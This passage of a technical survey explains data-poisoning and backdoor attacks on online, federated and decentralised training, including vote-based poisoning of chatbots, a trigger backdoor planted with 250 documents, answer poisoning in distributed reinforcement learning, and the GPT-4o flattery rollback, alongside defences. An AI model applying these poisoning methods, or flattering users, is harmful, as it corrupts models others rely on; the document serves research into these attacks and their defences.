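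| Clipping limit | Poisoned batch, no preparation | Unpoisoned batch after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Preparation matters only when clipping rules out a single huge update. The strictest limit largely stopped the attack on CIFAR-10, but strict clipping also slows honest training. The MNIST experiments instead capped each number in an update separately, and preparation took 200 steps. At the strictest cap, one poisoned batch without preparation left the model's accuracy at 98.3%, while the full attack reduced it to 51.3%.

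These federated results assume a powerful attacker. An attacker who controls only some of the clients has to cancel the honest updates in each round to keep the model on the planned course. The keyboard attackers left out this correction because they couldn't see the other clients' updates. Clipping makes it harder because a few clipped updates can't cancel many honest ones. The attacker must also know which batch will come last, or supply it.

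If each update takes effect immediately, the model breaks down before a monitor can react, as Pang and colleagues argue. An operator who tests every new global model before sending it to clients would catch the collapse and could keep the previous version. But the preparatory phase has already made that version sensitive, so another such batch could break it too. The operator would have to return to a model from before that phase, and the start of the phase is hard to find because accuracy barely changed.

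### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Testing a defence against known attacks can't show that it would withstand a better one. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence weak if a simple attack defeats it with a few poisoned examples, and strong if no number of poisoned examples can defeat it. A long memory only raises the number of points an attacker needs to move the running centre, while a limit on the attacker's share of the data stops them from moving it far enough to reach distant targets.

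*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a similar limit, called a certificate, for other learners. It assumes that each data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε, much as a small share of a service's users might be malicious. The attacker sees the model's whole history and may send any point within a permitted range. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's long-run average loss, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

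The proof assigns a score S to every possible setting of the model's parameters. Suppose that for every setting, and for every point the attacker might send,

current loss + expected change in S ≤ C

Adding up this inequality over many steps cancels every score S except the first and last. Their contribution to the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, so the long-run average loss is at most C. Any suitable S gives a valid upper bound, and the researchers look for the one with the lowest C. They consider only quadratic functions because a computer can then solve the problem efficiently.

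This restriction can make the certificate higher than necessary. For example, a hypothetical learner estimates an average with a learning rate of 0.1. Every honest value is 0, and 5% of the values come from an attacker who can send any value between −1 and 1. The attacker's best strategy is always to send 1, which produces an average squared error of 0.0050. The best certificate from a quadratic score is about 0.0064, nearly 30% higher.

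Bose and colleagues derived certificates for estimating an average and for two-class linear classifiers, and they explain how to extend the classifier certificates to more classes. They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Their attacks included flipping labels and adjusting the poisoned point to the current model. The resulting loss was always below the certified limit. A better attack might exist, so the true worst-case loss lies somewhere between the measured loss and that limit. The classifier certificates also rely on approximations that can only raise the limit.

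An operator can use the certificate to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. In the experiments, poor choices made the classifiers vulnerable. The calculation requires the distribution of the honest data, which an operator doesn't know in advance, so Bose and colleagues chose the settings using related tasks. For example, they used pairs of digits such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8 to choose settings for a classifier that distinguishes 1 from 7. The certificate no longer applies if the honest data drift far from anything the operator planned for.

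The certificate also limits only the average loss over a long period. A complete failure in one round out of 10,000 would hardly change that average, so even a valid certificate would not rule out such a failure. The certificate does not cover the networks that Pang and colleagues attacked, because Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

Their test closest to a current application used ratings of chatbot answers. An existing language model converted each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learned to predict from these numbers how helpful or correct people had rated the answer. The certificate covers only this linear model, not a chatbot that a developer trains using the predicted ratings.

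## Language models updated from users' votes and volunteers' computers

A developer can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The developer then adjusts it by preference tuning, which raises the probability of answers people liked and lowers the probability of answers they disliked. Paid labellers supply many of these judgements, but users also supply them when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

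A voter has less control than most of the attackers described so far, because the model writes the answer and the voter chooses only the prompt and the vote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could still train a model to give all other users false information.

### Voting for an answer the model would not normally give

The attacker can vote for a false answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Hillel and colleagues got the model to do so by asking it to flip a coin. One of their prompts tells the model to reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if the coin lands heads, and that no such species is known if it lands tails. The attacker votes for the first reply and against the second. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with the question that other users might ask, "What is a Wag?"

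Most of the experiments used KTO, a tuning method that works with single votes. For each vote, training reduces

loss = 1 − σ(v × β × (r − z))

Here v is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability of giving that answer to the original model's. The baseline z measures how far the model has drifted overall, β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An upvote therefore raises the probability of the answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, the probability may also rise for prompts that look quite different.

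A simplified case shows why a coin flip suits the attacker. Suppose the model can give only two answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote the false answer in a fraction p of attempts, and each upvote pushes the model by an amount proportional to 1 − p, since an answer that is already nearly certain can't become much likelier. The average push per prompt is then proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 1% or 99%. Also downvoting the true answer when it appears doubles the average push.

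The models mostly followed the prompt. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Of two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time, and Zephyr-7B, which was used for the main results, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it.

### Results in multiple-choice and open questions

The standard training set had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, rated the answers. An attacker would need about 400 coin flips to get 200 upvotes, which one person could do in a few days.

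The researchers asked the tuned Zephyr to choose between a true statement and a false one. Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false statement about the invented animals 5% of the time. The plain coin flip raised this to 51%, and adding the question raised it to 65%. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

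A model guessing at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time. The 51% may therefore mean that the model stopped favoring the true statement but did not learn the false claim about wags. Random guessing is a less plausible explanation for the 65% and the 81%.

The attack worked much less well on open questions. When users asked what a wag was, or what the S&P 500 was doing, the model gave its original answers, even after the researchers raised the attacker's share to 40% of 5,000 examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the false claims. For invented facts and false news, the attack therefore mostly failed on the kind of question people usually ask a chatbot.

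Preference tuning can teach a false fact when the attacker writes the training examples directly. When Hillel and colleagues paired the plain question with the false answer, 200 examples were enough for the model to give the false answer to 93% of open questions. An attacker who can only vote has more difficulty, probably because the model learns what to say after a coin flip, and only part of this carries over to the plain question.

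The exception was insecure code. The attacker voted for programs that fetched data from a financial website with `verify=False`, which turns off the check that the site is genuine, so an eavesdropper could read or alter the traffic. The tuned model used this setting in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. The training prompts also included an ordinary request for code for the same website, so the model had less to generalise.

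The researchers repeated the fictional-animal test with DPO, a tuning method that compares pairs of answers. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but the figures they report, 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open questions, suggest a much weaker attack.

### What the provider would have to do

The simulated provider trains on votes without screening them. It keeps prompts that dictate the answer, doesn't check who cast the votes, and lets one person supply a tenth of the data. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared sentences, rather than someone collecting them by voting on live answers. The tests of how often models follow the coin flip make this shortcut reasonable, but they don't show that a real provider would accept the votes.

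Several simple checks might stop the attack, though Hillel and colleagues tested none. A filter could look for upvoted answers that appear word for word in the prompt, as they do in the attacks on facts and news. A provider could also limit how much weight one account's votes carry, as Bursztein recommended after the false "not spam" reports at Gmail. The code attack would be harder to filter, because its prompt mentions only a setting that programmers legitimately use when testing.

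The simulation also includes only one round of tuning. In a service that tunes its model repeatedly, later votes might weaken the change, or the attacker might keep voting and strengthen it.

### Feedback in deployed models

Hillel and colleagues write that providers often rely on ordinary users for feedback and periodically update their models with it. By contrast, Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, says most other providers train on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months.

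Cursor is one of the clearest examples of online training. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the release of a Tab model trained this way to 12 September 2025. Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that writes code on request, and says one cycle takes about five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it before release.

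An attacker on such a service would vote by accepting suggestions. If one account accepted 1,000 insecure suggestions in a day, those would make up one in 400,000 of that day's requests. Tests of general programming ability would catch denial of service but could easily miss a preference for one insecure setting on one website. Nobody has published an attack on Cursor's training, so it is unclear how many accounts an attack would need.

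Users' votes can distort a model even when nobody is attacking it. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users.

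The episode is weak evidence about poisoning. Millions of people like being agreed with, so their votes add up, whereas an attacker has to produce the same effect alone. But it shows that ratings reached the training of a widely used model, and that a harmful change in behaviour passed the checks before release.

It is uncertain how far Twitter users changed the model behind Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that NIST lists as a victim of poisoning. Many of the racist messages Tay posted came from users telling it to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but didn't publish how Tay learned from conversations.

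### Whether more honest data protects the model

Hillel and colleagues used the false financial news to test, on a small scale, whether many honest votes would cancel out a few malicious ones. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They suggest that the ordinary examples do little to cancel out the poisoned ones because they concern other subjects.

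Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dilution on a far larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. The attacker added 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

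The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's. In contrast, the attack on the process-launch detector needed ten times as many fake launches when there was ten times as much honest data. A language model takes a training step on each batch of text, and steps on ordinary documents without the trigger phrase do little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones.

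The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^k))

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly the number grows.

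These models were not trained online. In the main experiments, the poisoned documents were scattered at random through a fixed dataset, so they kept appearing until training ended. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned tuning examples first, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them its success rate was close to zero. Clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German.

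Clean data that contradicted the backdoor weakened it faster. After Souly and colleagues planted the same language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. An operator has to know what the backdoor does to choose such examples, but doesn't have to know what triggers it.

The effect of poisoning on online training therefore depends heavily on which data the operator reuses. An operator who retrains on every past vote keeps mixing the old poisoned data back in, as in the main experiments. If each round uses only new interactions, as Cursor describes for Composer, a backdoor should weaken once the attacker stops. Neither study tested this. Souly and colleagues' attacker could also write whole documents, which a voter cannot do, so the figure of 250 documents does not convert directly into a number of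 votes.

### Learning from answers that other computers send

Volunteers can help train a language model by lending their computers. Some systems use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is easy to divide among many machines, which exchange only text, and text is far smaller than a model update. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on computers around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model released in 2025.

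*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies attacks on a version of this with no central aggregator. Each computer sends its sampled answers to all the others, then scores the answers and updates its own copy of the model. Two of the researchers work at Gensyn, which develops such systems.

The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. Each answer earns 1 if it has the right format and final result, and 0 otherwise. The method then calculates

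advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and makes every word of an answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The attack exploits the fact that all the words share one number. If a malicious computer sends a correct solution with an unwanted phrase in the middle, the other computers learn the phrase along with the solution.

The attack works best early in training. Suppose a question has 12 answers, and the attacker's three are correct while the honest models' nine are wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each malicious answer has an advantage of 1.73. Later, when six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the advantage falls to 0.58, and the correct honest answers, which lack the phrase, receive the same advantage.

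In the horizontal arrangement, all the computers answer the same questions. In the vertical arrangement, each computer chooses its own questions and supplies the whole group of answers, so an attacker controls what its answers are compared with. If all 12 answers in a group were correct, their advantages (their scores relative to the group) would be zero and the other computers would learn nothing from them. The attacker would therefore do better to send correct poisoned answers for half the group and nonsense for the other half.

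### Four attacks by one computer in four

Blagoev and colleagues ran four copies of Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), one of them malicious, for 100 rounds. They repeated each experiment five times. In the simplest attack, the malicious computer began its solutions to school mathematics problems with "All hail to the thief". Within about 40 rounds, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the phrase.

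A second attack taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5. The attacker picked problems that involve that sum, changed only that step, and kept the final result correct so that the answer would still earn the reward. After the attack, about 90% of the honest models' answers to such problems included the error. The honest models could not make the error and still reach the correct result, as the attacker had, and their accuracy on these problems dropped sharply. This attack requires the vertical arrangement, because the attacker has to choose the questions.

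In the third attack, the poisoned programs imported a code library that the attacker controlled. Eventually, more than half of the honest models' programs imported it too. The attacker could keep the library harmless during training and make it malicious once people were using the model.

The last attack was a form of denial of service. The attacker sampled 80 answers to each question and sent the longest correct one. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which would make the finished model slower and more expensive to run.

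A quarter of the computers is a large share for an attacker to control. When the researchers reduced this share in the horizontal arrangement, the attack with the inserted phrase eventually failed. In the vertical arrangement, the arithmetic attack lost little strength because even a rare attacker still supplied complete groups. Keeping the correct results secret from the participants didn't help, because the attacker sampled several answers from the model and assumed that the most common result was correct.

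### Screening the answers

If all the computers hold the same model, each can check whether that model could have generated an incoming answer. The researchers' check required every word or word fragment to be among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the inserted phrase and the code library, but it missed the false sum because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, because the model had in fact generated them.

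The second defence used a separate language model as a judge, which set an answer's reward to zero if it found any part of the answer wrong or irrelevant. A judge based on Qwen-2.5-14B completely stopped the inserted phrase and the code library. The false sum still spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers, which again spread because they were correct and relevant.

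Blagoev and colleagues also measured how many answers various judges accepted:

| Judge | Answers with the false sum | Answers with the inserted phrase | Good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains its reasoning | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, explains its reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 32 billion parameters, explains its reasoning | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

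Only the judge used in the defence caught nearly all the answers from both attacks, but it also rejected a quarter of the good answers. The largest judge accepted answers containing the inserted phrase much more often, and often treated the phrase as unimportant. None of these attackers tried to deceive the judge, and Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably worded answer might deceive it.

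Using the model being trained as its own judge failed completely. Training rewarded it for solving problems but not for judging correctly, and it ended up accepting everything.

For the long answers, Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. A stricter defence, which they didn't implement, would require each computer to publish the random numbers it used, so that another could reproduce its answers exactly. That should catch any invented text, but it works only if the computers run identical models. An attacker could still follow the procedure honestly many times and submit only the runs that suited it, unless the system assigned the random numbers.

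### Letting honest training wash a backdoor out

Volunteers can also carry out the training steps themselves. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a model's owner sends it to one outside trainer at a time, and each trainer performs a single step. Nobody averages the results, so a malicious trainer's step takes full effect. Honest steps then gradually weaken the backdoor, as they did in the keyboard model, an effect the researchers call absorption.

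They describe the contest with two numbers. The attacker needs τ malicious steps to plant the backdoor, and the backdoor survives up to π honest steps in a row. If a fraction p of the trainers is malicious and q = 1 − p is honest, an active backdoor lasts on average

A = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p × q^(π+1)) steps

because the owner must pick honest trainers π + 1 times in succession to remove it. Once removed, the backdoor returns after an average of R steps. In the attacker's best case, honest steps leave a half-planted backdoor alone, and R is 1/p. In the worst case, one honest step ruins the preparation, and R is 1/p^τ. The backdoor is then active for a fraction A / (A + R) of the time.

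Seddik and colleagues calibrated the model on ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 to mistake dogs with a small patch of pixels for birds. The attacker needed two steps, and the backdoor survived 27 honest ones. With those values, the formulas give:

| Malicious trainers | Time active, attacker's best case | Time active, attacker's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
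| 10% | 95% | 64% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.3% |

Absorption alone therefore offers little protection unless attackers are rare. In the experiment with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, the attack success rate was 99.5% after 10,000 steps of absorption alone.

The owner can add occasional checks. In the simulation, the owner verified 10% of the steps, detected 90% of the malicious steps it checked, and cut the chance of selecting the trainer responsible again by a fifth. The attack success rate fell to 7.2%, with no loss of main-task accuracy and under 3% more computing time. But the checks take time to work, and with half the trainers malicious, the attack success rate was still close to its maximum after 1,000 steps.

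Even the result after 10,000 steps is better than the stated rules suggest. At those rates, the owner would catch each malicious trainer about six times, leaving the group with roughly a fifth of the selections. According to the formulas, that is easily enough to keep the backdoor active. Perhaps the simulation penalised the malicious group more heavily than the paper's description implies.

Seddik and colleagues suggest their method could form a basis for protecting large models, including language models, but they tested it only on the image classifier. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that π could be much larger for some language backdoors, which faded over thousands of steps. The checks also require the owner to repeat a trainer's calculation, so they suit outside computers working on known data better than phones with private messages. They can't expose false votes, because the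 trainer's calculation is correct even when the votes are false.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when training will end, and so can't poison the last few steps before release. That is reasonable for a model that its owner trains for months and publishes once. But when a new version comes out every five hours, people use the model throughout its training, and the attacker can exploit the backdoor in any version that contains it.

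## Simulating attacks at the scale of deployed systems

Half of the trainers were malicious in the experiment on backdoor absorption, but only one client in about 80,000 was malicious in the single-round attack on the keyboard, so the results are hard to compare. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem across the field in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Researchers use different datasets, attack settings and measures of success, which makes it hard to tell which methods would matter in a real system.

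### What a simulation has to fix

To simulate an attack, a researcher has to choose the number of clients, how many the server samples each round, how many are malicious, and how to divide the data among the clients. The researcher also decides what the attacker knows, whether it can alter updates or only data, which rounds it attacks in, which aggregation rule the server uses, and how to measure the damage.

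Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, compared the choices researchers usually make when studying denial of service with those they considered realistic for a cross-device system, where the clients are phones or similar devices.

| Setting | Earlier studies | Realistic cross-device system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients sampled per round | All | A small fraction |
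| Malicious clients | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% if they alter updates, 0.1% if they alter only data |
| Poisoned examples per malicious client | About as many as an honest client holds | Up to 100 times as many |

They also argue that only two kinds of attacker are realistic. One breaks into the devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and adapts its updates to that model. The other changes only the data on the devices, once, without seeing the model. The second attacker can't learn about the model by using the app, because the version that serves users is not the one in training.

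### Dividing a dataset among clients

Companies keep their users' data private, so researchers usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen and colleagues point out that how the data is divided determines how similar the clients' updates are and how fast the model learns. The division also affects defences, because a malicious update is easier to spot when the honest ones are alike.

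The usual method is a Dirichlet split. In one common version, the researcher draws a random mix of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability density of the shares p₁ to p_K of K classes is proportional to

p₁^(α − 1) × p₂^(α − 1) × … × p_K^(α − 1)

The number α controls how uneven the shares are. With ten classes, each class makes up 10% of a client's images on average, and the standard deviation of that share is 0.3/√(10α + 1). This is about 1 percentage point when α is 100, 9 points when α is 1, and 21 points when α is 0.1. All clients hold nearly the same mix when α is 100, but most of a typical client's images come from one or two classes when α is 0.1.

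A Dirichlet split changes how often each label occurs on a client, but not what the examples look like. Real people also differ in handwriting, vocabulary and software. Some datasets keep these differences by recording who produced each example. FEMNIST, for instance, is a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Shejwalkar and colleagues wanted more clients than FEMNIST's 3,400 writers, so they divided each writer's images into ten parts using a Dirichlet split with α = 1. This gave them 34,000 clients with about 20 images each, but each writer's handwriting now appeared on ten clients. The researchers who studied the process-launch detector replayed real clients' tables from consecutive days, so they didn't need an artificial split.

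### How often the server selects an attacker

If a fraction p of a large population is malicious and the server samples m clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With 1,000 attackers among 1,000,000 clients and 100 sampled per round, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A typical small simulation has 20 attackers among 100 clients and samples 10 of them, and about 90% of its rounds include an attacker. (With so few clients, the exact calculation has to allow for the server not picking the same client twice.)

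The last column below represents a system as large as Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which Shejwalkar and colleagues say has about a billion installations. They say production systems use up to 5,000 clients per round.

| | 20 attackers in 100, 10 sampled | 1,000 in 1 million, 100 sampled | 100,000 in 1 billion, 5,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with at least one attacker | 90% | 9.5% | 39% |
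| Malicious updates per round, on average | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Malicious share of all updates | 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The bottom row matters most if the server clips updates. If each update is limited to size M, the attackers in the small simulation can move the average by up to 0.2M per round. In the million-client system they can move it by 0.001M per round on average, 200 times less, and about nine rounds out of ten include no attackers, so honest clients can use those rounds to undo the change.

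A small simulation can imitate rare participation by inserting an attacker at fixed intervals. Wang and colleagues put one attacker in every tenth round when they tested rare-input backdoors on Reddit posts. That frequency is close to the 9.5% in the example, but their rounds had only ten clients, so the attacker supplied a tenth of the updates in that round instead of a hundredth. One update in 100 was therefore malicious, a rate that random sampling would produce only if 800 of their 80,000 clients were malicious.

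### What an attacker can afford

Some studies of denial of service assume that attackers control a quarter of the clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, and an attacker who bought phones would still have to break their built-in protections. The attacker could instead rent a large, undetected network of infected phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. People with such skills and access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the clients, but could probably attack the server too.

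This argument is convincing for a system of Gboard's size. At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion, and even 0.01% of the clients would cost $2.5 million. But the limits are percentages of clients, so reaching them costs less in a smaller system. With a million clients, 0.01% is 100 phones, or $2,500, and $25,000 would buy ten times the limit. With 10,000 clients, 0.01% is one phone, and a company can't assume that an attacker will use only one.

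Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps out fake clients. If an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, they argue, the operator should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, consider fake accounts easy to create on web platforms, and note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019. That figure shows that Facebook could detect fake accounts in huge numbers, but not how many survived or what they cost. A fake social media account also doesn't need a phone that passes a security check. The assumption that the operator keeps out fake clients is therefore more plausible for a phone keyboard than for a service that learns from the clicks or votes of anyone who registers.

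In cross-silo systems, the clients are up to about 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely there, because the organisations have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. They simulated only poisoned data from the organisations' customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging.

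### How much damage realistic attackers did

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated denial-of-service poisoning with 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The server sampled 25 or 50 clients per round. Attackers who could only poison data mislabeled their examples. Attackers who could alter updates trained the model to increase its error, then scaled the resulting update to whatever size the aggregation rule would accept.

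According to the paper's introduction, plain averaging gave these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(The results section instead reports losses on FEMNIST of about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 points from altered updates.) Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that production systems are highly robust even with plain averaging, which they say was the only rule deployed applications used at the time.

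For altered updates, this conclusion depends on how they measured accuracy. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of updates, so their attacker could multiply its update by a number as large as 10²⁰. They acknowledge that a single such update stops the model from learning further. However, they record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which may have been before the first malicious update. Training on FEMNIST lasted 500 rounds, with 50 clients in each round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the first attacker appears after about 200 rounds on average, and at least one appears in about 92% of runs. Most runs would therefore end with a ruined model, even though its best accuracy was high.

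An operator who trains a model once could keep the version from before the attack, but online training has to continue. Larger rounds make the problem worse. With 5,000 clients per round, an attacker would appear in 39% of rounds, so a server that used plain averaging without checking the updates would rarely have time to recover between attacks.

The CIFAR-10 result is also odd because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The simulation may have made each sampled client malicious with that probability, instead of fixing the set of malicious clients in advance.

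The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks with the realistic shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on all three datasets. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the drop was usually below 1 point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering their updates. Accuracy kept rising under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with clipping.

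Clipping also takes little compute, because the server measures each update only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. Limiting how many examples each client may train on also worked well against poisoned data, and it required no special aggregation rule.

Even the accuracy losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues call small might satisfy some attackers. In the same paper, the researchers argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially and could go unnoticed. By that standard, a loss of nearly 5 points with clipping would be a partial success for the attacker.

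### Backdoors at realistic attacker shares

These experiments measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor hardly changes. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that attackers can get backdoors past advanced defences just by mislabelling data, citing Wang and colleagues' study of rare inputs. Their conclusion about simple defences therefore applies only to denial of service.

The keyboard attack gives a rough idea of how clipping affects a backdoor when 0.1% or 0.01% of clients are malicious. In rounds of 1,000 clients with a size limit of 15, planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" in one round took about 50 malicious updates. At 0.1%, a round contains one malicious client on average, so the attacker can't plant the backdoor in one round but could try to build it up gradually. If honest training undid none of this progress, the attacker would need about 45 updates at the size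 limit, which would take about 45 rounds on average at 0.1% and 450 at 0.01%.

The outcome depends on how much of the attack honest phones undo between the attacker's appearances, which is probably little if the phrase is rare. A test would have to combine rare inputs, clipping and an attacker who appears this rarely, and measure the attack success rate over hundreds of rounds.

### When poisoned data can match altered updates

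Shejwalkar and colleagues allow ten times as many malicious clients when the attacker only poisons data as when the attacker alters updates, because poisoning data doesn't require breaking into the devices. They also expect each data-poisoning client to do less harm, partly because unmodified software computes its update and some updates can't result from any data. For example, if part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, but an attacker who alters the update can send any value.

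Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this difference disappears in certain models. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and the server keeps a global one. Training minimises

total loss = sum over all users of [loss of the local model on the user's data + λ × (distance between local and global model)²]

where λ sets how strongly the two models pull on each other. For given local models, the best global model is their average.

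Suppose a model has one parameter and is the average of ten users' local models. Nine users are honest and have so much data that their local models stay at 0. To move the global model to 1, the attacker needs a local model of 10, because (9 × 0 + 10)/10 = 1. The attacker can produce it without modifying the software, by supplying enough data that fit a model of 10. The keyboard attack uses the same multiplication, but here it results from the data.

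The general proof follows the same path. It starts with an attacker who sends the server arbitrary gradients that settle down to a constant value g. The attacker next looks for a fixed local model that would produce the same gradient. With the squared penalty, the gradient is 2λ × (global − local), so the required model is

local = global − g/(2λ)

In the example, the honest users' gradients at a global model of 1 add up to 18λ. The attacker must cancel them with g = −18λ, which again gives a local model of 1 + 9 = 10. Finally, the attacker labels many random inputs as that local model would and trains on them honestly.

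By the theorem, an attack with gradients of this kind can drive the global model to a chosen target if and only if some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The theorem requires a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. It also requires that any user who supplies enough honest data eventually gets the local model those data describe. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

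The proof doesn't limit how much data the attack needs. For linear regression, one poisoned data point is enough, but its size grows in proportion to the number of users N, and its label in proportion to N², so a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead use many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows in proportion to N². A system with ten times as many users therefore requires about 100 times as much poisoned data. In a system with as many users as a phone keyboard, a limit on each client's data would rule out this second approach.

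The attack worked well in a small simulation by Farhadkhani and colleagues, with ten honest users who each had 6,000 MNIST digits and one attacker who wanted the model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker needed only 2,000 data points, which were random images near the boundaries between classes, where a label gives the most information about the model. Anyone who looked at the images would see that they weren't digits, but users in federated learning don't send their data to the server.

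The version that sent gradients directly failed when the penalty used the distance itself instead of its square. With that penalty, each user's pull on the global model can't exceed λ, which limits it much as clipping would.

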